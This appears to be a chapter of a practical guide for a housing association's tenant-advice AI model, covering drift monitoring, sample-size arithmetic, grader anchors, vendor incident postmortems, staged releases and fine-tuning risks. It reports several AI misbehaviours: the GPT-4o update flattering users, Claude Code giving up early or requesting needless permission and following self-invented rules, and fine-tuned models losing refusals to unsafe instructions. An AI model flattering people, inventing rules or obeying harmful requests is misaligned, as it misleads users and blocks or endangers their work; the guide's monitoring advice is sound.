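A regression set also goes out of date as people's questions change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided 479,000 English prompts by date, type of user and region, and built 192 settings from these groups. In each setting, they trained a model on one group of prompts and tested it on another.

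For each setting they did the following:

1. They trained a small open-weight model on 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from one group, such as the early months, with the answers that OpenAI's models had given.
2. They trained a twin of that model on prompts that matched the test, for example by including the later month from which the test prompts came.
3. They gave both models the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

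The study's headline figure is a "73% average loss". This is the share of comparisons that the twin won, averaged over all settings. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%, or that 73% of the answers were wrong. The average also combines very different results:

| What differed between training and test prompts | Twin won | Twin lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% |
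| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The first row matters most for maintenance. The twin's lead there is small, at 54% of comparisons excluding ties, but the gap tended to widen as the training prompts got older.

The result for types of user is harder to explain. Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity between groups of prompts with a score called MAUVE, on which 1 means practically identical. Prompts from different types of user scored 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.54 for prompts from different dates. Yet the twin won about twice as often with user types, so something besides the amount of change must be involved. One possibility is that heavy users send many near-copies of the same template. The researchers kept only unique prompts, but near-copies could still have ended up in both the twin's training data and its test.

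The study's 81 trained models come from training three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts. The total of 57,600 test prompts counts 100 for each of the 192 settings, once for each base model. The total of 4.68 million training prompts counts a training set again for every setting that uses it. The 27 sets hold about 225,000 prompts between them.

The study did not test frontier models, so it is unknown whether the losses carry over to them. Its models had 7 to 14 billion weights and learned to follow instructions from a few thousand examples, whereas a frontier model learns from far more varied material. The 14-billion-weight model did no better than the 7-billion-weight model from the same family, but that range is too narrow to extrapolate from. The results apply most directly to an operator that has trained a small model on its own customers' past questions.

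The more relevant finding for the association, which uses a supplier's large model, is that the prompts themselves changed. Randomly chosen groups of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 for similarity, while groups from different dates scored 0.54. Tenants' questions probably change more slowly than those put to a new general-purpose chatbot, but the association should still add recent questions to its regression set every quarter. It should also keep an older part of the set unchanged so that it can compare results over time.

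### Answers that go out of date

When a rule changes, some of the stored answers become wrong. After April, a test case that still expects "four weeks" would fail the assistant for giving the right answer. After each change, staff should find every case that depends on the rule, write the new answer and keep the old one beside it. If a reply matches the old answer, they can then tell that it is out of date, which is more useful than knowing only that it is wrong.

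Staff can narrow down the cause by asking the question again with the current rule pasted in. If the assistant now answers correctly, the search probably failed to supply the rule. If it still answers "four weeks", the model is not using the text it was given.

Experiments suggest that this second failure is a real risk. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), cited by Seegmiller and Preum, tested how well models answer questions about a passage they are given. Performance fell by up to 70% as the passages diverged from the versions in the models' training data. The experiments concerned rewritten passages in general, so they cannot predict how often an assistant will repeat an old tenancy rule. But they suggest that updating the index may not be enough, and that staff should test the answers afterwards.

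An assistant that writes software has the same problem when a code library changes, because a function it learned in training may no longer exist. The equivalent test is to run its code against the library version in use.

### Reading a sample of live conversations

The regression set covers questions that staff thought of. The association needs a random sample from its question log to learn how the assistant handles what tenants ask now. It should take one question per conversation, because answers within a conversation tend to be right or wrong together. Complaints are a good source of new regression cases, but they cannot give the overall error rate because most tenants who get a wrong answer never notice.

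Reviewers can also become stricter over time, as Chatbot Arena's voters did. A team could detect this by mixing in some of last year's answers, unlabelled, and checking whether they now score lower than they did then.

An overall average can hide a serious fall in accuracy on one topic. If one question in ten concerns heating grants, a 20-point fall in accuracy on those lowers the overall figure by only two points. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild fall in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when it graded 30% of the conversations with its better grader. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of grading. The association should draw extra cases from rare but important topics, and weight each topic by its true share of questions when it calculates the overall figure.

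#### Privacy

Tenants may mention debts, illness or a violent partner, and few expect staff to read it. Removing names only partly protects them. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of a person's activity can identify them even when the identifier in the log reveals nothing. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which software for finding personal details missed most of the sensitive content.

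Stronger privacy protection makes the review less informative. An automated summary of what tenants asked about exposes very little, but a reviewer can't use it to check whether a particular tenant was given the right notice period. To check that, the reviewer needs to know the type of tenancy, but not the tenant's name or address.

A reasonable compromise for the association is to review 100 conversations a week, or about 2% of the total if each contains one question. It could remove names and addresses first, limit access to two trained reviewers, delete the review copies after each comparison and explain all this on the page where tenants type their questions. Sampling only tenants who agree would be less intrusive, but they may ask different questions from the rest. Using an automated grader may also expose the conversations to another company.

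### How many answers to grade

Suppose the association has improved its grant answers since the earlier example, and reviewers now find 94% of all answers correct. It wants to detect a fall to 91%, which would mean 150 more wrong answers a week out of 5,000.

The number of cases it needs depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and 5% is a common choice. Power is the chance of an alarm when the fall is real, and 80% is common. If p₁ is the accuracy before and p₂ the accuracy after, the number of graded answers needed in each period is approximately:

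n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. For this example:

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,205

The association therefore needs about 1,200 graded answers from before the suspected fall and another 1,200 from after it. Smaller samples detect only larger falls:

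| Graded answers in each period | Fall from 94% detected four times in five |
|---|---|
| 100 | To 81% |
| 400 | To 88% |
| 1,200 | To 91% |
| 9,500 | To 93% |

At two minutes per answer, reviewing 1,200 answers takes 40 hours, so doing it every week would be a full-time job. Reviewing 100 a week takes a little over three hours and reaches 1,200 in 12 weeks. The association should then compare one quarter with the next and not draw conclusions from the weekly figures, because a change from 90% one week to 95% the next could easily be due to chance.

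Comparing quarterly averages can be slow to reveal a decline. If accuracy falls by 3 points halfway through a quarter, that quarter's average drops by only 1.5 points, and the comparison probably won't show the decline until the end of the next quarter.

A regression set needs fewer questions because the same questions are run before and after a change, and only those whose results change affect the calculation. Suppose 4% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, a net fall of three percentage points. The calculation becomes 7.84 × (0.04 + 0.01) / 0.0009, or about 435 questions. A set of that size is practical to run before every change of model or prompt, but it can only detect a fall in accuracy on the kinds of question it contains.

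### How many measures to watch

A monitoring dashboard makes it easy to track 20 measures and set an alarm on each. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of staying quiet. If the 20 measures are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Staff would see a false alarm in about two weeks out of three and would soon stop investigating. If the measures move together, fewer weeks have a false alarm, but the average is still one false alarm a week. Even a single measure, tested independently every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

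One remedy is to test each of the 20 measures at a stricter level of 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5% or less. But each measure then needs about 2,300 graded answers per period instead of 1,200. Putting alarms on fewer measures requires less grading. Three measures compared once a quarter make 12 tests a year, which at the 5% level means one false alarm about every 20 months. The other 17 can stay on the dashboard to help staff investigate.

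Repeating a test each time a new result arrives can also cause false alarms. Li simulated a common version, which compares recent results with a baseline at the 5% significance level after every new observation. It raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed.

Staff can check a running score as often as they like. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for each wrong answer and by 0.968 for each right one. If 94% of answers are right, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 1.5 + 0.94 × 0.968, which is almost 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the score ever reaching 20 to at most one in 20. If accuracy is only 91%, the score tends to grow and takes roughly 430 graded answers to reach 20.

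This looks like much less work than checking 1,200 answers per period, but it assumes the association knows its starting accuracy exactly. A long run of good results also pushes the score close to zero, so a later fall in accuracy takes longer to detect. Li used a more elaborate score of this kind, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, and got false alarms in 3% of runs where nothing had changed.

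### Using a model as the grader

Automated grading makes larger samples practical. The grader receives the question, the assistant's answer and the current rule, and returns a verdict. Before relying on it, staff should compare its verdicts with their own on a few hundred answers.

An imperfect grader makes a fall in accuracy look smaller. Suppose it passes 95% of right answers but also 20% of wrong ones. When the true accuracy is 94%, the measured accuracy is 90.5% (0.95 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.06), and when the true accuracy is 91%, the measured accuracy is 88.25%. To detect this smaller difference, the association needs about 2,900 answers per period. For weekly tests, it might also lower the significance level to 1% to avoid frequent false alarms. That would raise the number to about 4,400, which is still within the 5,000 questions it receives each week. Grading them would cost about $7 a week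 at the price Li gives for a strong grader, $0.00156 per short item.

However, the grader is also a model that a supplier can change. If an update makes it stricter, so that it passes only 92% of right answers, the reported score drops from 90.5% to 87.7% even though the assistant hasn't changed. That is a bigger drop than the real three-point fall in the assistant's accuracy would cause.

Li addresses this with anchors, which are old answers that people have already graded. The current grader keeps re-scoring them alongside the live conversations. Since neither the anchors nor their human grades change, a shift in the scores it gives them must come from the grader.

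To test the idea, Li switched the grader from one Gemini model to another partway through simulated runs. Using 200 anchors and re-scoring one for every five live items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. It never attributed the change in scores to the product, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the new grader was more lenient and the product alarm responded only to falling scores.

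In a better test, Li instructed the same model to grade more strictly, and the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. The method needs enough anchors to work. In a separate test that used a simulated harsh grader and 50 anchors, with one anchor re-scored for every 20 items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

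When both alarms sound close together, Li's rule is to treat the grader as the cause, even if the product has also got worse. Staff should therefore check the product again after correcting the grader. They must also update the anchors when a grading rule changes, or a grader that correctly applies the new rule will appear to have drifted.

Even an unchanged grader can become less reliable when the conversations change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues tested this in *PromptOps* (2026), using online-shop chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. They repeatedly adjusted the grader's instructions to bring its scores closer to the human ratings, then abruptly changed the proportion of conversations with each rating. With one method of adjustment, the typical gap between the grader's score and the human score rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, and the adjusted grader then did worse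 than one still using the original instructions. Further adjustment narrowed the gap to 0.52.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested 12 combinations of grader and method. All of them ended up better than the original instructions, but most did not regain their earlier advantage. Real operators may do worse, because the experiment supplied a human rating immediately after every turn. The association should recheck its grader against human reviewers whenever the mix of questions changes noticeably, as after the heating grant announcement.

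### Setting alarms and naming who responds

The NIST workshops suggest that many organisations have not settled these basics. Rao and colleagues report that attendees asked how to tell when a model has become stale, whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and who can act on problems found through monitoring. How often to monitor remained an open question.

An alarm is harder to investigate when the logs are split across systems. The association's website, the model's supplier and the repairs contractor each keep their own records. If the assistant confirmed a booking that never reached the calendar, staff have to match entries across all three. This would be much easier if every system recorded the same reference number for each request, but the outside companies would have to agree.

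Attendees also said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to review the results, and that customers may not want to pay extra for it. They said companies have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad. These are the views of people who chose to attend workshops in spring 2025, so they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common each one is.

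The association could fit the essential checks on one page:

| Check | When | Alarm | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 emergency questions | Daily, and after every change | Any failure | IT officer, the same day |
| 435 regression questions | Before and after every change | A significant fall | IT officer, before the change goes live |
| 4,400 live answers, graded by a model | Weekly | A significant fall at the 1% level | Service manager, within two days |
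| 200 anchors | Weekly | A shift in the grader's scores | IT officer, before anyone acts on the weekly result |
| 1,200 live answers, reviewed by people | Quarterly | A significant fall at the 5% level | Service manager, within a week |

The service manager needs the authority to stop the system answering questions on a topic, and to send those questions to staff, before anyone has found out why accuracy fell. Otherwise, at 5,000 questions a week, a three-percentage-point fall in accuracy adds 150 wrong answers for each week the investigation takes.

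## Tracing a fall in quality and undoing the change

When tenants complain or an alarm sounds, the service manager can send the affected topic to staff, but somebody still has to find out what changed and undo it. The usual order of work is:

1. Confirm that the answers have got worse.
2. Find which tenants, topics and dates the fault affects.
3. Replay saved requests on the old and new versions.
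4. Change one part at a time until the fault disappears.
5. Roll back, which means returning the system to its previous version.
6. Add the failure to the regression set.

Operators can roll back before tracing the cause if the wrong answers could hurt someone and the previous version is safe. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that Microsoft's on-call engineers favoured quick measures like this. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents in the study, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code.

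### Confirming and locating the fault

Staff should first rule out an ordinary outage, which the wording of a supplier's status page can make sound like a fall in quality. Anthropic's notice of 27 November, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), concerns requests that returned errors, not worse answers.

The next check is to rerun the regression set and pick out the cases whose result changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more of these cases got worse than chance would explain. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the system is no worse, each changed case is equally likely to have gone either way, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

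Suppose that 21 of the association's 435 cases changed. If 17 got worse and 4 got better, the p-value is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a fall. If 12 got worse and 9 got better, it is 0.33, which is little evidence. Kübler and colleagues confirmed falls as small as 0.3% with this test, but if one case in ten changes its result, a fall of 0.3 percentage points needs about 30,000 cases to reach significance.

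Once the fall is confirmed, staff can group the bad answers by date, topic and software version, and compare the date the fall began with their record of changes. Asking the model why it went wrong is no substitute for this analysis. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, software founder Drew Breunig thinks a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right.

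### Replaying requests and changing one part

A replay has to use everything the model originally received, including the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the settings. It should also use a test copy of the repairs calendar so that it doesn't book real plumbers.

Suppose the association updated its search tool on Monday and shortened its system prompt on Wednesday. Staff replay 100 questions with each combination:

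| Search tool | System prompt | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 94 |
| New | Old | 93 |
| Old | New | 92 |
| New | New | 81 |

Neither the new tool nor the shorter prompt does clear harm alone, but together they can lower quality. The tool might return old rules alongside current ones, and the prompt might no longer tell the model to use the latest. Testing each change separately before release would have missed this, so staff should also test the exact combination that tenants will use.

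After rolling back, staff should check that the old version is in place. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* mentions a user who reported finding brevity instructions in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. That is one person's report, but the check is worth doing because rerunning the failed questions takes only minutes.

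### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three faults its engineers found, all of them in how it served the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Undone |
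|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word triggered a fault in the compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

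The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

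Anthropic already ran benchmarks and spot checks and released changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early routing fault also affected few requests. Even if it had turned every misrouted request's answer from right to wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, which a noisy test can easily miss. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

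The compiler fault was harder to find. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem. Its engineers removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

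Users' specific examples helped Anthropic separate the faults. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty word-selection method with an exact one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

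In its status notice of early September, Anthropic described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). An operator could not have known from this that the share had reached one in six for an hour.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, combines a Claude model with a system prompt, connected tools and code that manages long sessions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic attributed weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was not affected, so the association's assistant would have worked as before.

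On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Long reasoning had sometimes made the program look frozen, and in internal tests, medium effort had been much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic restored it to high on 7 April.

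A second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce processing when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

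That fault had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

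Anthropic added the brevity instruction on 16 April, alongside the Opus 4.7 model. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% fall for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

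Users had been collecting evidence of their own. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Her team had an automatic check for signs that Claude was giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the check went from no alerts in early March to about ten a day.

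Her logs were better evidence that something had changed than of what had changed. The analysis linked the decline to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting changed only the display, and that the absence of reasoning from saved transcripts had probably distorted the measurements. He pointed to the lower effort default and to a February change that let the model decide how long to reason. His reply did not mention the fault in idle sessions. The analysis also had a weak baseline because the detailed logs for January had been deleted, according to the version posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

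Anthropic said users' feedback and reproducible examples allowed it to find the problems. It promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to add gradual releases and observation periods for changes that might make Claude less capable.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

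Unlike the faults at Anthropic, this one produced a warning before release, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, though none of them measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was a poor test for flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

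After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for flattery before release, blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and announcing small updates along with their known limitations.

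A later update shows why it helps to measure more than the fault being fixed. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, in results OpenAI itself published, the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of the company's measures.

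### Why diagnosis takes weeks

Overlapping faults can make a correct fix look like a failure. All three of Anthropic's serving faults were active in the last days of August 2025. If engineers had repaired only the router, users would still have reported stray Thai characters, and the engineers might have concluded that they had fixed the wrong part.

Tracing a fall in quality also takes longer when staff and customers use different setups. When users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in autumn 2025, the company moved all its staff to the public setup and removed more than 60 internal switches that varied how the service ran. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how engineers matched complaints to the hardware behind each reply and retested old versions of the program. They found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware,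 but no single large cause.

OpenAI's investigation missed a fault that Fitch, a user, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault had shipped on 1 October 2025 and altered the settings passed to other programs that Codex ran. It produced no clear error message and appeared only in public releases on computers with certain configurations. On 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings, Fitch reported the fault and how to reproduce it.

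Automated monitoring often fails to detect such faults. At Microsoft, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control. Chen, Yan and colleagues note that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Their data end in February 2024, so monitoring may have improved since.

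The number of complaints varies from week to week. If the association normally receives 20 a week, chance will produce a week with 30 or more about once a year. Several tenants describing the same unusual symptom is better evidence of a fall in quality than a higher total.

Staff should also consider that a change may be deliberate. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June, it launched Fable 5 with undisclosed restrictions that could alter answers to some questions about language-model research. It withdrew the restrictions two days later. Its community head, Edwin Arbus, has since called the failure to tell users a mistake, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work, and attributed some later complaints to Claude following rules it had made up during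 long tasks.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches. The operator gives the new version to a small group, called a canary, and compares the two versions before releasing the new one more widely. The navigation company Waze estimated that this process can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

Testing a release on a small group of users reveals only large failures. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a first stage, usually lasting between a few hours and a day, that is used only to detect severe problems. Later stages, at 10%, 50% and 100% of users, are used to measure subtler effects. The choice of measures matters as much as the choice of stages. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to one release tool, suggests starting with response time, errors and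 system load, none of which reveals a wrong answer.

If the association gives a new version to 5% of tenants, it will get about 250 answers a week from that version. Detecting a fall from 94% to 91% takes about 1,200 human-graded answers from each version, so the trial would need nearly five weeks. With half the tenants on each version, 1,200 answers from each would arrive within four days, though grading both sets would take 80 hours. With the same split, using the imperfect automated grader described earlier would require about 2,900 answers from each version, which would take just over eight days to collect.

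A sensible plan is to try the new version on 5% of tenants for two days, then on half of them for nine days. Each tenant should stay on one version so that nobody gets conflicting advice. Because both groups ask questions at the same time, a sudden rush of heating grant enquiries should affect them equally, whereas it could skew a comparison between one month and the next.

The observation period also has to be long enough for the fault to appear. A trial of only short, new conversations would not have revealed Claude Code's problem with idle sessions. If the association changes how its assistant handles rent, the trial should include a day when rent is due.

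### When rollback is impossible or unsafe

An operator cannot return to a model that its supplier no longer serves, and an alias may offer no way to request the earlier version. Restoring an old program can also lose data. If the new booking program has saved appointments in a format that the old one cannot read, going back could lose them. Staff should therefore test restoring the old program before they release the new one, and keep a backup of the data in the old format.

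Restoring an old version brings back everything that was wrong with it. If the association restores its whole March index to fix a search fault in May, the assistant will go back to telling tenants to give four weeks' notice. Staff should restore the old search settings and keep the current rules.

A security hole in the old version is more serious. Suppose an update to the search tool stops outsiders from reading tenants' conversations but makes the answers worse. Going back would expose those conversations again, possibly after attackers have learned where to look from the update's announcement. The association should keep the update and turn off whichever new feature is causing the bad answers. If it cannot turn off that feature without losing the security fix, it should take the assistant offline and send questions to staff until a corrected version is ready.

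Rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on a wrong answer. The association needs to search its question log for the affected dates, contact the tenants who were given the wrong notice period, and check the repairs that the assistant confirmed against the calendar to find any it never booked.

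## Retraining and refreshing a system without breaking it

When the tenancy rules change or tenants start asking new things, there is no earlier version worth going back to. The association has to update the assistant, and any update can break answers that were right before. Its options run roughly from the cheapest to the dearest:

| Update | What it can cure | What it cannot cure |
|---|---|---|
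| Correct a source document | A changed rule, and so a changed right answer (concept drift) | Faults in the search or the model |
| Rebuild the retrieval index | A search that returns old or irrelevant passages | Gaps in the documents themselves |
| Revise the system prompt | New kinds of question, or a change in tone or format on the supplier's side | Missing facts |
| Fine-tune the model | A lasting change in what users ask that better documents and instructions have not cured | Facts that will soon change again |
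| Move to another model | Supplier drift that no prompt corrects, or knowledge that has grown too old | The association's own outdated documents |

Different kinds of update don't always rank in the same order by cost. Switching to another model may mean changing one line of a program, with most of the expense in retesting everything.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that an operator should first put new information into documents or other storage outside the model, watch how the system uses it, and change the weights only for patterns that prove stable. Staff can correct or delete a stored item without retraining anything. The argument has no experiments behind it, but the notice period shows why it makes sense. Staff can replace "four weeks" with "two weeks" in a document within minutes, but they have no line of text to correct once training has spread the rule across billions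 of weights.

### Updating on a schedule or on a trigger

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 weekly questions concern notice periods, and the association rebuilds its index once a quarter. A new rule on notice periods will take six and a half weeks on average to reach the index, and the assistant will give about 325 wrong answers in that time. If the person who signs off a new rule also starts a rebuild, tenants can get the right answer the same day.

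A fall in measured accuracy is a worse trigger. Those 50 wrong answers a week lower overall accuracy by one percentage point, and the association's quarterly review is too small to detect a fall of less than about three. Known events, such as a new rule, a new repairs contractor or a notice from the supplier, should therefore trigger most updates. A monthly rebuild can pick up changes that nobody reported.

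The association should fine-tune the system only when reviewers find a lasting fault that the cheaper updates have failed to fix. Each round of fine-tuning carries its own risks, and a fixed schedule would make the association take them even when nothing needs fixing.

*AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), recommends running tests at least daily and after every change to the model or prompts. If both are due to change, it advises testing the new model with the old prompts first.

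### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a question with the answer the operator wants. The training program measures how far the model is from producing that answer, using a number called the loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token of the wanted answer, and n is the number of tokens. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.1 at the start of "two weeks", that token adds 2.30 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The program then works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight w, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

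w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. The program takes one step per batch of examples, and a full pass through the examples is called an epoch.

LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for retraining by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, a common setting, LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

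### Loss of earlier abilities

The training loss is calculated only on the new examples. Because answers about notice periods and repairs depend on many of the same weights, a training step that improves answers about notice periods can spoil answers about repairs, and the loss doesn't penalize this. A severe decline in earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes other examples, often old ones, into the new training set.

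Fine-tuning a model on new tasks can cause only a mild loss of performance on earlier ones. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to write code, then summarise German text, then answer science questions. Without replay, scores on the earlier tasks ended an average of 2.3 points below their peak. When examples from a safety collection were replayed during training, the average loss was at most 1.2 points, even though none of those examples came from the earlier tasks.

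That experiment tested only the tasks the researchers had just taught, so it does not show how the training affected the models' other abilities. An operator that fine-tunes on heating grants should rerun its regression cases for every other topic.

### Weakened safety behaviour

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals even when the new examples are harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

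Later experiments have mostly confirmed this on newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama and a Mistral model on the same two collections, five times each with different random seeds, then gave the trained models 440 unsafe instructions from a test called SORRY-Bench. The share that the models carried out rose substantially for every pairing of model and collection. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model carried out 73% of the instructions with one seed and 82% with another, so an operator that trains and tests only once may get an unusually safe or unsafe model. However, the paper's footnotes link to versions of both models without instruction training, which would have had less safety behaviour to lose.

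*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and training topic, using instruction-trained models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. In 15 of them, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than the original, averaged over seven tests. The training topic did not reliably predict how far refusals fell. After training on programming, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell by 0.3 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 78.1% to 13.6%. Refusal rates also varied with the test used. One medically trained model refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one collection and 22.1% in another.

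These were single runs of one training recipe on models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. There is less evidence for larger models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two Qwen3 models with medical versions trained from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight model, so the larger model was no better protected. None of these results shows how much safety a supplier's largest current models would lose.

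Researchers have not settled why training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights' structure, which ordinary training overwrites. Seth and colleagues trace this explanation partly to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), but note that other researchers have found no such clean separation between safety and other abilities.

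### Which remedies work

*DataRx* (2026) found that taking smaller training steps (a lower learning rate) as a precaution generally reduced accuracy on the new task and still left Mistral substantially less safe.

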